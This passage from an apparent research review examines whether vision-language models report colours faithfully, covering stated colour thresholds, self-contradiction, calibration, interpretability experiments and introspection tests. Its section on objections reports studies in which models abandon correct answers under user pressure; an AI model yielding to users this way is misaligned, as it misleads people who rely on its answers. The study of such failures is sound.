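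Newer ones have replaced all of these models, and better models may examine the picture as well as recognise it. They may also have learned from the altered illusions that researchers have since published, so each new test needs new pictures.

### A blue tie under yellow light

Sellars's tie is a famous example in philosophy, so a model could recite that too. It is still a good test item if we vary the tie's colour and the light separately.

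Suppose we describe light by its amounts of red, green and blue, with daylight as 1, 1 and 1 (the numbers are invented). A surface reflects a certain share of each. In this simplified picture, the amount of each colour that reaches the camera is the amount in the light multiplied by the share the surface reflects.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from a yellow lamp | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
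| Share that the blue tie reflects | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Light that reaches the camera | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

In daylight the camera would receive 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 from the tie, so the tie would look blue. Under the lamp, the green value is the largest, so the tie looks green. A white card next to the tie reflects all the light, so its pixels show the lamp's colour. Dividing the tie's values by the card's gives the daylight values.

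Without the card, nobody could work this out from the tie's pixels, because a green tie that reflects 0.10, 0.36 and 0.24 would look exactly the same in daylight as the blue tie does under the lamp. We can use that green tie to make three more pictures: one in daylight, one under the lamp, and a close-up where the tie fills the frame. With the close-up, we also say that the photographer used either daylight or a yellow lamp.

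For each picture, we ask what colour the tie looks and what colour it is. In the first three cases, the question must not mention yellow light, or the model could get the clue from the text. The camera's automatic colour correction must also be off. A bare reactor responds to the tie's pixels, a reciter repeats Sellars's story whenever a tie appears under yellow light, and a reporter takes the conditions into account. Their replies would be roughly as follows.

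| Picture | Bare reactor | Reciter | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue tie, lamp, white card | "Green" | "It looks green but it's really blue" | "It looks green, but the light is yellow, so it's probably blue" |
| Green tie, daylight, white card | "Green" | "Green" | "Green" |
| Green tie, lamp, white card | "Green" | "It looks green but it's really blue" | "It looks green, and allowing for the light it probably is" |
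| Close-up, light unknown | "Green" | "Green", or the story again | "Green if that's daylight, blue if it's the lamp" |

The picture of the green tie under the lamp distinguishes the reciter from the reporter, because the story that the tie is blue is now false. It serves the same purpose as the altered illusion. When the tie in the picture is blue, both say that it looks green and is blue.

The close-up would also expose a device that automatically divides every colour by that of the white card. Such a device would name the right colour in the other three pictures without ever holding back. The close-up has no card, but the device would still say "green" just as confidently.

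If we also accept "I can't tell under this lamp", a model could pass by giving that answer for every picture. To prevent this, we can measure how often it gives this answer when the light is misleading or unknown, and subtract how often it does so in good light. A model that answers "I can't tell" for 80% of the difficult pictures and 10% of the easy ones scores 0.7, and one that always gives this answer scores 0.

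A model might still have learned to say "looks" whenever a picture is yellowish. To check, we can change the lamp to red or blue, swap the tie for a scarf or a mug, and ask how the customer could find out the colour. If the model suggests taking the tie to a window, we can show it a photograph of the tie by the window. A reporter should then say "it's blue" without hedging and take back any earlier "green".

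## Whether models apply colour words by the standards they state

The colour of an all-blue tie is hard to name only in misleading light. But many things are only partly one colour, and anyone who calls them "red" has to decide how much red is enough. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models and people what standard they used, then checked whether each followed it.

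A stated rule is useful for the inference test. If a model's rule is that an apple is red when at least half of it is red, and the model can tell that only a fifth of a particular apple is red, it follows that the apple isn't red. The rule is also a claim about how the model uses a word, so it has some bearing on self-knowledge.

### Partly coloured drawings

Nemitz and colleagues collected black-and-white line drawings of 220 objects and added 25 simple shapes. A program coloured in each drawing, patch by patch, at 13 levels from 0 to 100%. Some objects got their usual colour, like a red ant, and some got an unusual one, like a blue strawberry. Shapes such as pentagons have no usual colour. The researchers asked five models what colour the object in each image was, and also asked them for a rule for how much of an object must be a colour for the object to count as that colour.

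Suppose the rule sets the threshold at X% and the drawing is Y% coloured. The answer is *faithful* if it is the colour's name when Y ≥ X and "white" when Y < X. The table scores four answers from Claude Opus 4.6 about an apple that was 10% red. The researchers asked for the rule at different points, in case the order mattered.

| When the model gave its rule | Threshold | Answer | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
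| In the same reply as the colour | 30% | "Red" | No |
| After seeing the apple, before naming its colour | 30% | "Red" | No |
| After naming the colour | 75% | "White" | Yes |
| Before seeing the apple | 65% | "White" | Yes |

The apple falls short of every threshold, so "white" was the answer that followed the stated rule each time. In the second case, Opus had just described the apple as "predominantly white" and put the red area at 15–25%, so its answer broke its rule even by its own estimate.

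Opus was still the most faithful of the five models. Nemitz and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour priors. This seems to be the rate at the coverage level where it did worst, whereas the next table gives averages over all levels. Each figure in the table is the gap, in percentage points, between how often a model named the colour and how often its rule required it to.

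| Model | Usual colour | Unusual colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 22 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33 | 31 | 23 |

Every model did worst on objects in their usual colour. When only 20% of such an object was coloured, all five models named the colour for most objects, while people chose "white" about 70% of the time. Four of the models named a colour for 15–25% of the object drawings that had no colour. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did this, and no model did it for blank shapes.

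*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a similar result with greyscale pictures of 708 kinds of object. Three other models gave the expected answer, "gray", only 15 to 23% of the time. That result is harder to interpret because a snowman in a greyscale picture is arguably white, and "white" would have counted as wrong.

The colour prior explains why a model calls a mostly white apple red. It doesn't so easily explain the blue strawberries, since a prior for red should make "blue" less likely. Nemitz and colleagues suggest that recognising the object is enough to activate the prior, which then competes with the picture and the rule. Alternatively, the models may treat the white parts of a strawberry as uncoloured paper, because ripe strawberries aren't white. This would be less likely with a pentagon, which can be white as easily as any other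 colour.

The thresholds the models stated changed with how much of the picture was coloured. For objects in their usual colour, Qwen3.5-9B gave a threshold of 30% when the drawing was blank and over 60% when it was fully coloured. GPT-5's threshold rose by only about three points over the same range. The thresholds did not drift in this way when the models gave their rule before seeing a picture. Nemitz and colleagues conclude that the models construct a rule in response to the picture instead of retrieving a stable one.

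A model could in principle follow a rule whose threshold changes. If its threshold is X = 30 + 0.3Y, then Y ≥ X whenever Y is at least 30/0.7, or about 43, so the model would only have to switch from "white" to "red" at about 43% every time. But the thresholds it stated would range from 30 to 60, and we couldn't learn from any one of them where it actually switched.

### The comparison with people

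The 173 people in the study each judged 90 drawings. They also set a slider to the percentage of coverage at which they would call an object a given colour. One group did this before seeing the drawings and the other afterwards. Nemitz and colleagues compared these stated thresholds with the applied ones, the coverage at which people's answers switched from "white" to the colour.

| When people set the slider | Stated threshold | Applied threshold |
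|---|---|---|
| Before the drawings | 60% | 33% |
| After the drawings | 52% | 26% |

Under the scoring rule used for models, only about 30% of people's answers were faithful at the worst coverage level, compared with about 40% of GPT-5-mini's. The researchers still call people faithful, because more than 80% of people's answers fitted the applied threshold at every level.

This second score is much easier to get. A thermostat with the wrong numbers on its dial can still switch reliably at the same temperature each time, even though the dial shows a different one. The score shows that people were consistent, but it can't show that they followed the rule they stated. Nemitz and colleagues report it only for people.

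The researchers excuse people because people misjudge areas. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people overestimated by 10 to 20% how much of a scene a colour covered. Someone with a 60% rule might therefore think a drawing that is 45% red has reached 60%, and call it red in good faith. This excuse doesn't apply to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, because they estimated the coloured area accurately when asked.

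The data support only part of this argument. Nemitz and colleagues didn't measure how these participants judged areas. Even if participants overestimated by 20 points, those with a 60% rule would have switched at 40%, not 33%, and those with a 52% rule at 32%, not 26%. With an error of 10 points, most of the gap remains. A simpler explanation for the rest is that people don't know very well at what percentage they switch.

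The other three models also overestimated the coloured area, which could partly explain why their answers didn't match their stated rules. The estimate a model gives in reply to one question may not be the one it uses to answer another. For the apple that was 10% red, Opus's estimates ranged from 10–15% to 30–40%, depending on when the researchers asked for the rule.

People answered by choosing one of three buttons, including "white", while models replied in their own words. The "white" button may have reminded people that an uncoloured strawberry could count as white.

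The difference between kinds of drawing is better evidence against the models. People switched at about the same coverage for ants, blue strawberries and pentagons, but the models switched much earlier for objects than for shapes. Drawings of objects contain more dark lines than shapes do, so Nemitz and colleagues compared drawings with similar amounts of visible colour. All five models were still less faithful on objects in their usual colour, by 5 to 32 percentage points. For people, the difference was about two points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. A general tendency to overestimate areas wouldn't produce this pattern.

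People who stated a rule first both set a higher threshold and switched later, which is some evidence that their rules influenced their answers. But these are group averages. The evidence would be more convincing if individuals who chose 80% switched later than individuals who chose 30%.

### Contradictions about a single picture

Asking for a threshold is odd, and the inference test needs more ordinary connections, such as the one between "scarlet" and "red". Since at least 2019, researchers have checked whether models contradict themselves in related answers about a picture. As *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out, such checks show that two answers disagree but not which one is wrong, or why.

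Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, tested eight small open models on 670 questions about whether two things in a photograph had the same colour or material. When they changed "same" to "different", the answer should have changed, but on 31.4% of the questions it didn't.

They then asked about each object separately. All eight models described a frisbee in one photograph as white and a dress as red, yet seven of them got the comparison wrong. In 66.3% of all the wrong comparisons, the model's own two descriptions implied the right answer, so most of the errors weren't failures to name the colours. Each model was biased towards answering "same" or "different", whatever the picture showed. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, correctly judged 97% of the pairs that differed but only 26% of those that matched.

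These answers came from separate conversations, so it's debatable whether any one speaker contradicted itself. Wu and Latecki also gave seven of the models their own descriptions and repeated the question in the same conversation. In 1,054 cases, the descriptions implied a different answer from the model's first one. The models went against their descriptions in 206 of those cases with the photograph still in view, and in two without it.

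The descriptions were right far more often than the direct answers, though going against a description can be reasonable if a second look at the picture shows that it was wrong. The models could evidently infer "different colours" from "white" and "red" in text, but they didn't always use that inference when they answered about a picture. A good score on colour inferences in text could therefore overstate how well a model handles its colour answers about images.

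Larger models may do better. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) includes a test that pairs statements about pictures with their negations, though the test is not about colour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave contradictory answers to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for up to 87%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B for all of them, because it gave the same answer every time.

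The choice of questions matters a good deal. Suppose a model ignores the picture and answers "yes" with probability *p*. On a pair that needs opposite answers, such as "Is the mug red?" and "Is the mug not red?", it contradicts itself with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability *p*, whatever the question. On a pair like "Is it scarlet?" and "Is it red?", it contradicts itself only if it answers "yes" and then "no", which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.9, the model contradicts itself on only 9% of these pairs, but on 82% of pairs whose questions require opposite answers. Tested only on the scarlet and red pairs, it would appear to know that scarlet things are red just by usually saying "yes". A fair test therefore needs both kinds of pair. It also needs an object such as a crimson mug, which is red but not scarlet, to catch a model that treats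 the two words as synonyms.

*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for answering equivalent questions about an image consistently. Success on familiar kinds of question is less informative after such training, so a test with new colour words is more useful.

### Confidence and accuracy

Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model how sure it is of each colour answer and compare that with how often it is right. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), for example, the prompt asks a vision-language model for an answer and then for a confidence score as a percentage. A model is *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives 80%, and so on for other scores. The usual measure of error sorts answers into groups by confidence and computes

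Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|,

where group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, *a*ₖ is the share of them that are right and *c*ₖ is their average confidence.

A model can get a perfect score on this measure even if its confidence doesn't vary with its reliability. Suppose it names the colours of all 50 ties correctly in daylight, but only 30 of 50 under a yellow lamp. If it gives a confidence of 80% every time, its calibration error is zero, because it is right about 80 of the 100 ties. But its confidence doesn't reflect the difference the lamp makes, which John had to learn about in the tie shop. Sellars requires speakers to know their own reliability, and a closer test of that is whether confidence falls when the conditions get worse.

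The people in Nemitz and colleagues' study passed a test of this kind. They rated their confidence after every drawing, and they were least confident when 20 to 55% of the drawing was coloured, which is also when they were least faithful to their rules. The researchers didn't ask the models for confidence ratings.

Studies of other visual questions suggest that a model's confidence could mislead us about colour. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorts the wrong answers that models gave with high confidence. Most involved features that weren't in the picture or that the model had misperceived, and in some the model's prior expectations had overridden the picture. A strong colour prior might similarly lead a model to confidently call a blue strawberry red.

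*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests whether a model's confidence score depends on its written account of an image and of its own reasoning. When the researchers changed parts of that account, the confidence that Qwen3-VL-8B gave for its reading of the image stayed nearly the same in about 64 to 73% of cases, and in 70 to 79% after training meant to improve its calibration. A model that has just written that the light in a photograph is yellow ought to be less confident in "green". A score that doesn't depend on the written account might still depend on the image, but it would be poor evidence that the model can justify its confidence.

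Colour itself has had less attention. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) uses the dotted plates with hidden digits that opticians use to test for colour blindness. It measures *perplexity*, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the probability the model gives that answer. In one model, perplexity averaged about 4 for the digit that people with normal vision see, equivalent to a probability of 25%. It was about 70, equivalent to 1.4%, when the model had to answer as someone with a form of red–green colour blindness would. So models simulate colour-blind vision poorly, but this result doesn't show whether they can identify which of their own colour answers are likely to be wrong.

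### Good and bad objections

A report is open to challenge, so a model that makes reports should take back "blue" when given a good reason and otherwise keep it. Many experiments measure only how often models give in to users who are wrong. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about images that they had first answered correctly. On average, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in 11 to 60% of cases, depending on the model and on when the user gave the answer. When the user gave it along with the question, simply stating it had more effect (58%) than claiming authority (45%).

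A model could do well on such a test just by never changing its answer. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore also included users who were right. They asked yes-or-no questions about pictures, including some about colour, and tested an older model, Qwen2-VL-7B, before and after two kinds of training.

| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Wrong answers it corrected | Right answers it gave up |
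|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 13% |
| Trained to resist wrong opinions | 6% | 0.5% |
| Trained to describe the picture and assess the opinion first | 29% | 3% |

The first kind of training nearly stopped the model from giving in, but it also made the model ignore most users who were right. The second kind helped the model tell users who were right from users who were wrong.

Pi and colleagues also replaced some pictures with written descriptions that contained the answer, such as a sentence about a boy in a blue shirt. GPT-4o changed 12.4% of its answers in response to users' opinions when it had the picture, and 7.5% when it had the description. The other models also changed fewer answers when they had the description. A user's doubt may therefore influence a model's answer about a colour more when the answer comes from an image than when it comes from a sentence.

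Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, challenged ten newer models on their answers to questions about computer-generated pictures. Most questions were about geometry and physics, but the simplest only required the model to look, for instance to count the blocks in a stack. The challenger either asserted a different answer, with or without a reason, or asked "Are you sure about that?" The asserted answer was false if the model had been right and true if it had been wrong. Some results for the simplest questions follow.

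| Model | Wrong answers it corrected | Right answers it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 2% |

Claude Sonnet 5 gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so a user could learn nothing about the picture from its changes of mind. Grok 4.6 almost never gave up a right answer, but it also kept most of its wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap between the two columns. These gaps are only a rough guide, because the columns come from different questions and a model's wrong answers tend to be on the harder ones.

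The models also had little opportunity to reason before answering. Jawaid and colleagues turned extended reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and set it to low for the other four models in the table, and all had to reply in three short lines. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the length of the reply affects whether a challenge makes a model give in or correct itself, and a challenge that contains no information can help a model find its own mistakes if it may reason first. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges make models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. Both results could be correct for different models and formats. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that one model reworked the answer and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working.

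A correction can be true without being justified. "Actually the answer is five" gives no reason, whether it is true or false, so the model can only check it against the picture. To test whether a model responds to reasons, we can give it the same reason about two pictures, chosen so that the reason is good for only one of them. One picture shows a white strawberry in blue light, next to a white plate that also looks blue. The other shows a blue strawberry in daylight, next to a white plate that looks white. Suppose the model has answered "blue" both times. A speaker who responds to reasons would then reply roughly as follows.

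| The user's objection | White strawberry, blue light | Blue strawberry, daylight |
|---|---|---|
| "The white plate looks blue too, so it's the light" | Withdraws "blue" | Keeps "blue" and replies that the plate looks white |
| "I don't think so" | May keep or withdraw "blue" | Keeps "blue" |

A model that changes its answer in response to anything that sounds like a reason would fail on the second picture, and one that keeps its answer whatever reason it is given would fail on the first.

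### Whether breaking a stated rule matters

Suppose a woman says an apple has to be at least half red to count as red, then describes an apple that is only 30% red as red. We would probably tell her that her rule was wrong, but we wouldn't conclude that she can't recognise red.

Few people could give a good rule for "red" if asked. In Nemitz and colleagues' study, even people who saw the same set of drawings showed almost no agreement on the threshold. The researchers expected this, because participants were asked to set a personal standard with the slider. No single percentage would work anyway, because a red apple is white inside, and a red car has black tyres and a lot of glass.

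Recognising red also can't consist in applying a threshold, because anyone applying the rule "at least half of it is red" must already be able to tell which parts are red. The drawings mostly test how much of an object must be coloured before a model applies the colour word to the whole object. When more than 55% of the drawing was coloured, both models and people named the colour nearly every time.

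Breaking a stated rule still counts against a model as a failure of inference, even if the rule's threshold was arbitrary. If someone claims that an apple must be 30% red to be red, that this one is about 20% red, and that it is red, the three claims can't all be true. On Brandom's account, they have to give one up. Opus's answers committed it to much the same three claims about its apple.

Researchers could then point out the conflict to the model. A person would probably lower the number, which is as good a response as taking back "red". If the model also lowered its number and then kept to it for new drawings, it would be treating its rule as a commitment. If it apologised and then broke the new rule just as often, its rules would have little to do with how it uses the word.

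It is less clear that these results count against self-knowledge in Sellars's sense. John had to learn which light to trust, but he didn't have to know how much of a striped tie must be green for him to call it green. A model could likewise misjudge its threshold and still know which light to trust.

The answers about uncoloured drawings are stronger evidence against colour recognition than the cases where models break their stated rules. When a model calls a strawberry red although the drawing contains no red, its answer can't have come from the colour shown. The model therefore fails the source test, regardless of the rule it stated or how well it reasons from "red" to "not green".

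## Evidence from inside the model

The source test checks whether a model would have answered differently if the colour in the picture, and nothing else, had been different. Researchers can run the test by changing the picture, or by changing the model's activations while it processes the picture.

### Changing only the hue

Golovanevsky and colleagues found a photograph of each of their 575 objects in its usual colour on a white background, then changed the object's hue but kept its texture, shading and brightness. Black and grey objects needed special rules because they have almost no hue. The new colours came from those that one of the models, LLaVA-Next, rated least likely for the object, so the picture conflicted strongly with the colour prior.

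Three models, each with about 7 billion weights, answered questions about a pictured object, such as "What color is this strawberry?", and about that kind of object in general, such as "What color are most strawberries?" The right answer to the second question is "red" even when the picture shows a blue strawberry. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", new colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", new colour |
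|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

The answers to "this" questions mostly pass the source test. Golovanevsky and colleagues don't report how often a model was right about both pictures of the same object, but we can calculate a minimum. For LLaVA-Next, it is 82.1 + 81.7 − 100 = 63.8% of the objects. For those objects, only the hue changed, and the answer changed with it. The minimum is about 69% for the other two models. The true figures are probably higher, because a model that misnames the colour in one picture of an object is likely to have trouble with the other.

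The models' answers to the "most" questions have a different fault. When the picture showed a blue strawberry, the models often answered "blue" to a question about strawberries in general. A parrot trained to squawk "blue" at blue things would also say "blue", whatever the question. So an answer can come from the colour shown and still be a poor report, because it doesn't answer the question. A more charitable explanation is that someone who shows a blue strawberry while asking about strawberries seems to want an answer about that one. It would help to know how people respond to the same pictures and questions, but the study had no human participants.

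### Reading the answer at each layer

Golovanevsky and colleagues also looked at how the answer develops inside the model. Normally a model computes a score for each word only after its last layer. In a *layer read-out*, researchers apply that final step to an earlier layer:

*z*ₗ(*w*) = *u*(*w*) · norm(*h*ₗ).

Here *h*ₗ is the vector at the last position after layer *l*, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and *u*(*w*) is the list of weights the model uses to score the token *w*. The scores roughly indicate what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

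On "this" questions about recoloured objects, the colour in the picture usually led by the middle layers and stayed ahead. On "most" questions, the lead sometimes switched between the prior and the picture. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that models start with the prior and move to the picture in the middle and late layers. This fits LLaVA-Next, where the lead changed at least once for 58% of the recoloured objects. It fits Qwen2-VL (25%) and Janus-Pro (11%) less well, and in Janus-Pro the changes were more often towards the prior.

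A read-out can also miss information in an early layer if it is in a form that only later layers turn into words. The result also depends on which tokens the researchers count. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the same recoloured objects and counted six written forms of each colour word, such as "blue" with a capital letter or a space in front. On average, the picture's colour overtook the prior 36% of the way through the layers in one model and 71% in another.

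### Steering towards the picture

A read-out only observes the model. To find out what causes the answer, Golovanevsky and colleagues built a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change what it does. They gave the model each recoloured picture twice, once with the "this" question and once with the "most" question, and averaged the difference in activations over all *D* pictures:

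*s*ₗ = (1/*D*) Σ (*h*ₗ(this) − *h*ₗ(most)).

They then added *s*ₗ to the activations at the last position in four neighbouring layers. To steer towards the prior instead, they used the opposite vector in a separately chosen range of layers.

They tested this on cases that the model had at first got wrong. Steering towards the picture changed the answer in 89.9% of these cases for LLaVA-Next, 93.6% for Qwen2-VL and 94.0% for Janus-Pro. Steering towards the prior worked in only 46 to 57% of cases. The 92.5% average in the paper's summary therefore covers only answers that were wrong at first, and only steering towards the picture, which is the easier direction.

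The vector changes which source the model relies on and doesn't stand for any particular colour. The same vector moves the answer from "red" to "blue" for a blue strawberry and from "yellow" to "purple" for a purple banana. Its effect on attention supports this interpretation. In LLaVA-Next, the vector raised attention to the image by up to 40%, compared with 13% for changing "most" to "this" in the question. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can control whether the answer comes from the picture, but not what else the model can do with the colour it finds there.

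### Why the prior loses here and wins elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with those of Nemitz and colleagues, who found that colour priors led models to call mostly white drawings red. The models in that study were newer, so age doesn't explain the difference, but the pictures might. Golovanevsky and colleagues' strawberries are blue all over, so nothing in the picture supports "red", the answer the prior favours. In the drawings, only a small part of a strawberry may be red, but that part supports the same answer as the prior, and the alternative is "white".

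A calculation with invented numbers shows how one prior could produce both results. Suppose a colour word's score is 10 times the share of the object that has that colour, and "red" gets 7 extra points if the object is a strawberry.

| Picture | Score of the colour word | Score of its main rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry, all blue | "Blue": 10 | "Red": 7 | "Blue" |
| Strawberry, 20% red and 80% white | "Red": 2 + 7 = 9 | "White": 8 | "Red" |
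| Pentagon, 20% red and 80% white | "Red": 2 | "White": 8 | "White" |

This can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that models would be slow to call a partly blue strawberry blue, and they weren't. But it shows why a model can do well on fully recoloured objects and still be influenced by its priors. A good source test should include objects only partly or faintly coloured.

### Information that is present but not used

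When a model calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected it and not used it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues investigated this with *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input, such as its colour, from the model's activations.

The probes could already detect the colour a tenth of the way through the layers, where they scored above 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). By the middle they scored above 0.99. Their confidence was also about the same whether the model went on to favour "blue" or "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models see the colour but don't always act on it.

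A probe shows that information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. That isn't enough to say that the model "sees" a colour. A classifier could also tell a blue banana from a yellow one by the average of the pixels in an image file, and nobody thinks that the file sees the banana.

It's also unclear how many of the cases were real failures. The researchers counted a failure whenever the usual colour scored higher than the picture's colour after the last layer. By this measure, the smaller InternVL2 model failed on 42% of the pictures, but elsewhere in the paper its accuracy on a subset of the same pictures is 84%. In that model, the colour words were often far down the list of likely next tokens, perhaps because its answers began with another word, such as "The". If so, some of the cases counted as failures may have been right answers.

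Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested what causes the answer using *activation patching*, the same method Gandikota and colleagues used. They ran nine of the models on a picture of a blue banana, for example, and replaced the activations at one layer with those from a run on a yellow banana. Replacing them at every position changed 60 to 84% of answers from the picture's colour to the object's usual colour.

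This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it mostly measures how often the model answered the two pictures differently before the researchers replaced any activations. Once they have replaced the activations at every position, no information from the blue banana reaches the later layers, so the model can only give the yellow banana's answer.

Replacing only the activations at the image positions changed 51 to 84% of answers, while replacing only those at the text positions changed at most 2%. So at that layer, the colour information that affected the answers was still at the image positions, and later layers had yet to retrieve it. Gandikota and colleagues found something similar for letters and shapes.

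### Swapping one colour for another

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to changing a model's representation of a colour. They looked for a direction in the activations for each of six colours. For red, for example, they averaged the activations at positions that showed a red shape and subtracted the average over all the shapes. They took a second set of directions from probes they trained to detect each colour.

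They then swapped the directions while a model processed a photograph. If *a* is the direction for red and *b* the direction for blue, each with length 1, the swap turns the vector *h* for a patch of the image into

*h* − (*h*·*a*)*a* + (*h*·*a*)*b*.

The product *h*·*a* measures how far the patch points in the red direction. If it is 5, for example, the formula subtracts 5 units of red and adds 5 units of blue. The researchers started with 60 photographs of real objects, kept those whose colour the model named correctly, and swapped in each of the other five colours.

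| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probes | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| New colour named, using the probes' directions | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| New colour named, using the averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The probes detected colours almost perfectly, yet in two of the models the directions they found had almost no effect on the answer. A probe can rely on something that accompanies the colour but plays little part in producing the answer.

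The averages worked much better, even though they came from computer-drawn shapes in a single shade of each colour and the test used photographs in natural light. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL wrote an otherwise normal description of a red rose but called it blue.

Colour may be harder to change when the picture contains a colour word. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the Stroop task, in which a word such as "blue" appears in letters of another colour. Interventions on the colour alone succeeded in 37 to 41% of cases, depending on the prompt's wording. The vectors for the written words were about twice as long as those for the colours, and changing both the word and the colour had about the same effect as changing the word alone. So a source test should include pictures with misleading labels, such as a blue strawberry in a box marked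 "red".

Savietto and colleagues also compared the directions for 100 hues and found that they form a closed ring, as hues do, with the greens bunched together. DeVries thinks sensations of colour have this kind of pattern. The researchers say the bunching reflects the categories of language, though they leave open whether the language model causes it. A simpler cause may be that they spaced the hues evenly on a standard computer colour wheel, which contains a wide range of greens that people find hard to tell apart.

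An intervention that changes a model's answer identifies a cause of that answer, but it doesn't show that the model has a colour concept. If a scientist stimulated Brandom's parrot so that it squawked "that's green" at red things, we would know more about what causes its calls, but the parrot still wouldn't know what follows from calling something green.

### Whether the consequences change as well

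A stronger experiment would change the internal representation of the colour and then check whether the model's inferences change along with its answer. Suppose a model is looking at a picture of a red strawberry. Partway through the language model, we swap red for blue at the positions that show the fruit, and ask:

- What colour is the strawberry?
- Is its colour closer to that of a tomato or a pair of jeans?
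- Would it suit someone who asked for red fruit?
- What kind of fruit is it?

The first three answers should change and the last should not. We should ask each question in a separate run, so that the model can't work out the rest from its answer "blue". We should also repeat the test with a random vector of the same length, to check whether any large disturbance has the same effect.

Suppose that each of the three colour answers changes for 80% of the pictures. If one internal state controls all three, they could change together for as many as 80% of the pictures. If they depend on separate processes that succeed or fail independently, all three will change for only 0.8³, or about 51%. A high joint rate wouldn't prove that one state controls all three, because some pictures may be easier to alter than others. We could also make the swap gradually stronger for a single picture. If one state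 controls all three answers, they should switch at about the same strength.

If only the colour name changed, the swap would have affected the model's choice of word and little else. This would resemble the case of RDS, who couldn't name colours but could still sort them. If all three answers changed together, the model would also be reasoning from the state that produces the word "blue". This would be good evidence that the two abilities Brandom requires of an observer are connected in the model.

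The effect of a swap depends on where we make it. Savietto and colleagues made theirs in the image vectors before the language model processed them, which is much like repainting the rose. Any inferences the model normally draws about blue roses would probably have followed. A swap just before the model produces its answer might change only the word. The best place is after the model has retrieved the colour but before it has chosen a word.

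Neither Golovanevsky and colleagues nor Savietto and colleagues asked questions about consequences, so their experiments are evidence about where the model's answer comes from, but not about inference.

### Reports about the model itself

Researchers have proposed criteria for when we should believe a model's statements about itself, such as "I'm thinking about the colour blue". Some of these criteria are also useful for colour reports about objects, such as "The strawberry is blue", but others would be a mistake to apply.

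In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) proposed four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. The state's influence on the description must be internal, which rules out a model that works out its state by reading what it has just written. Finally, the model must represent the state *as* its own before describing it. In Lindsey's example of this last criterion, researchers push a model towards the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that word has become more likely, without having first represented the state as its own.

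To test these criteria, Lindsey used *concept injection*. The researchers record the activations that go with a concept, add them to the model during an unrelated conversation, and ask whether it notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and they reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The researchers ask a yes-or-no question because injecting "love" makes the word "love" more likely but doesn't obviously make "yes" more likely. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

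Other researchers have since found the effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, including traces in the probabilities of words the model didn't output. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two much larger models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3 detected an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 31.7% and at most 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Three quarters of Qwen3's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it. Even the detection is uncertain, because under one of the settings that worked, Qwen3 also reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time.

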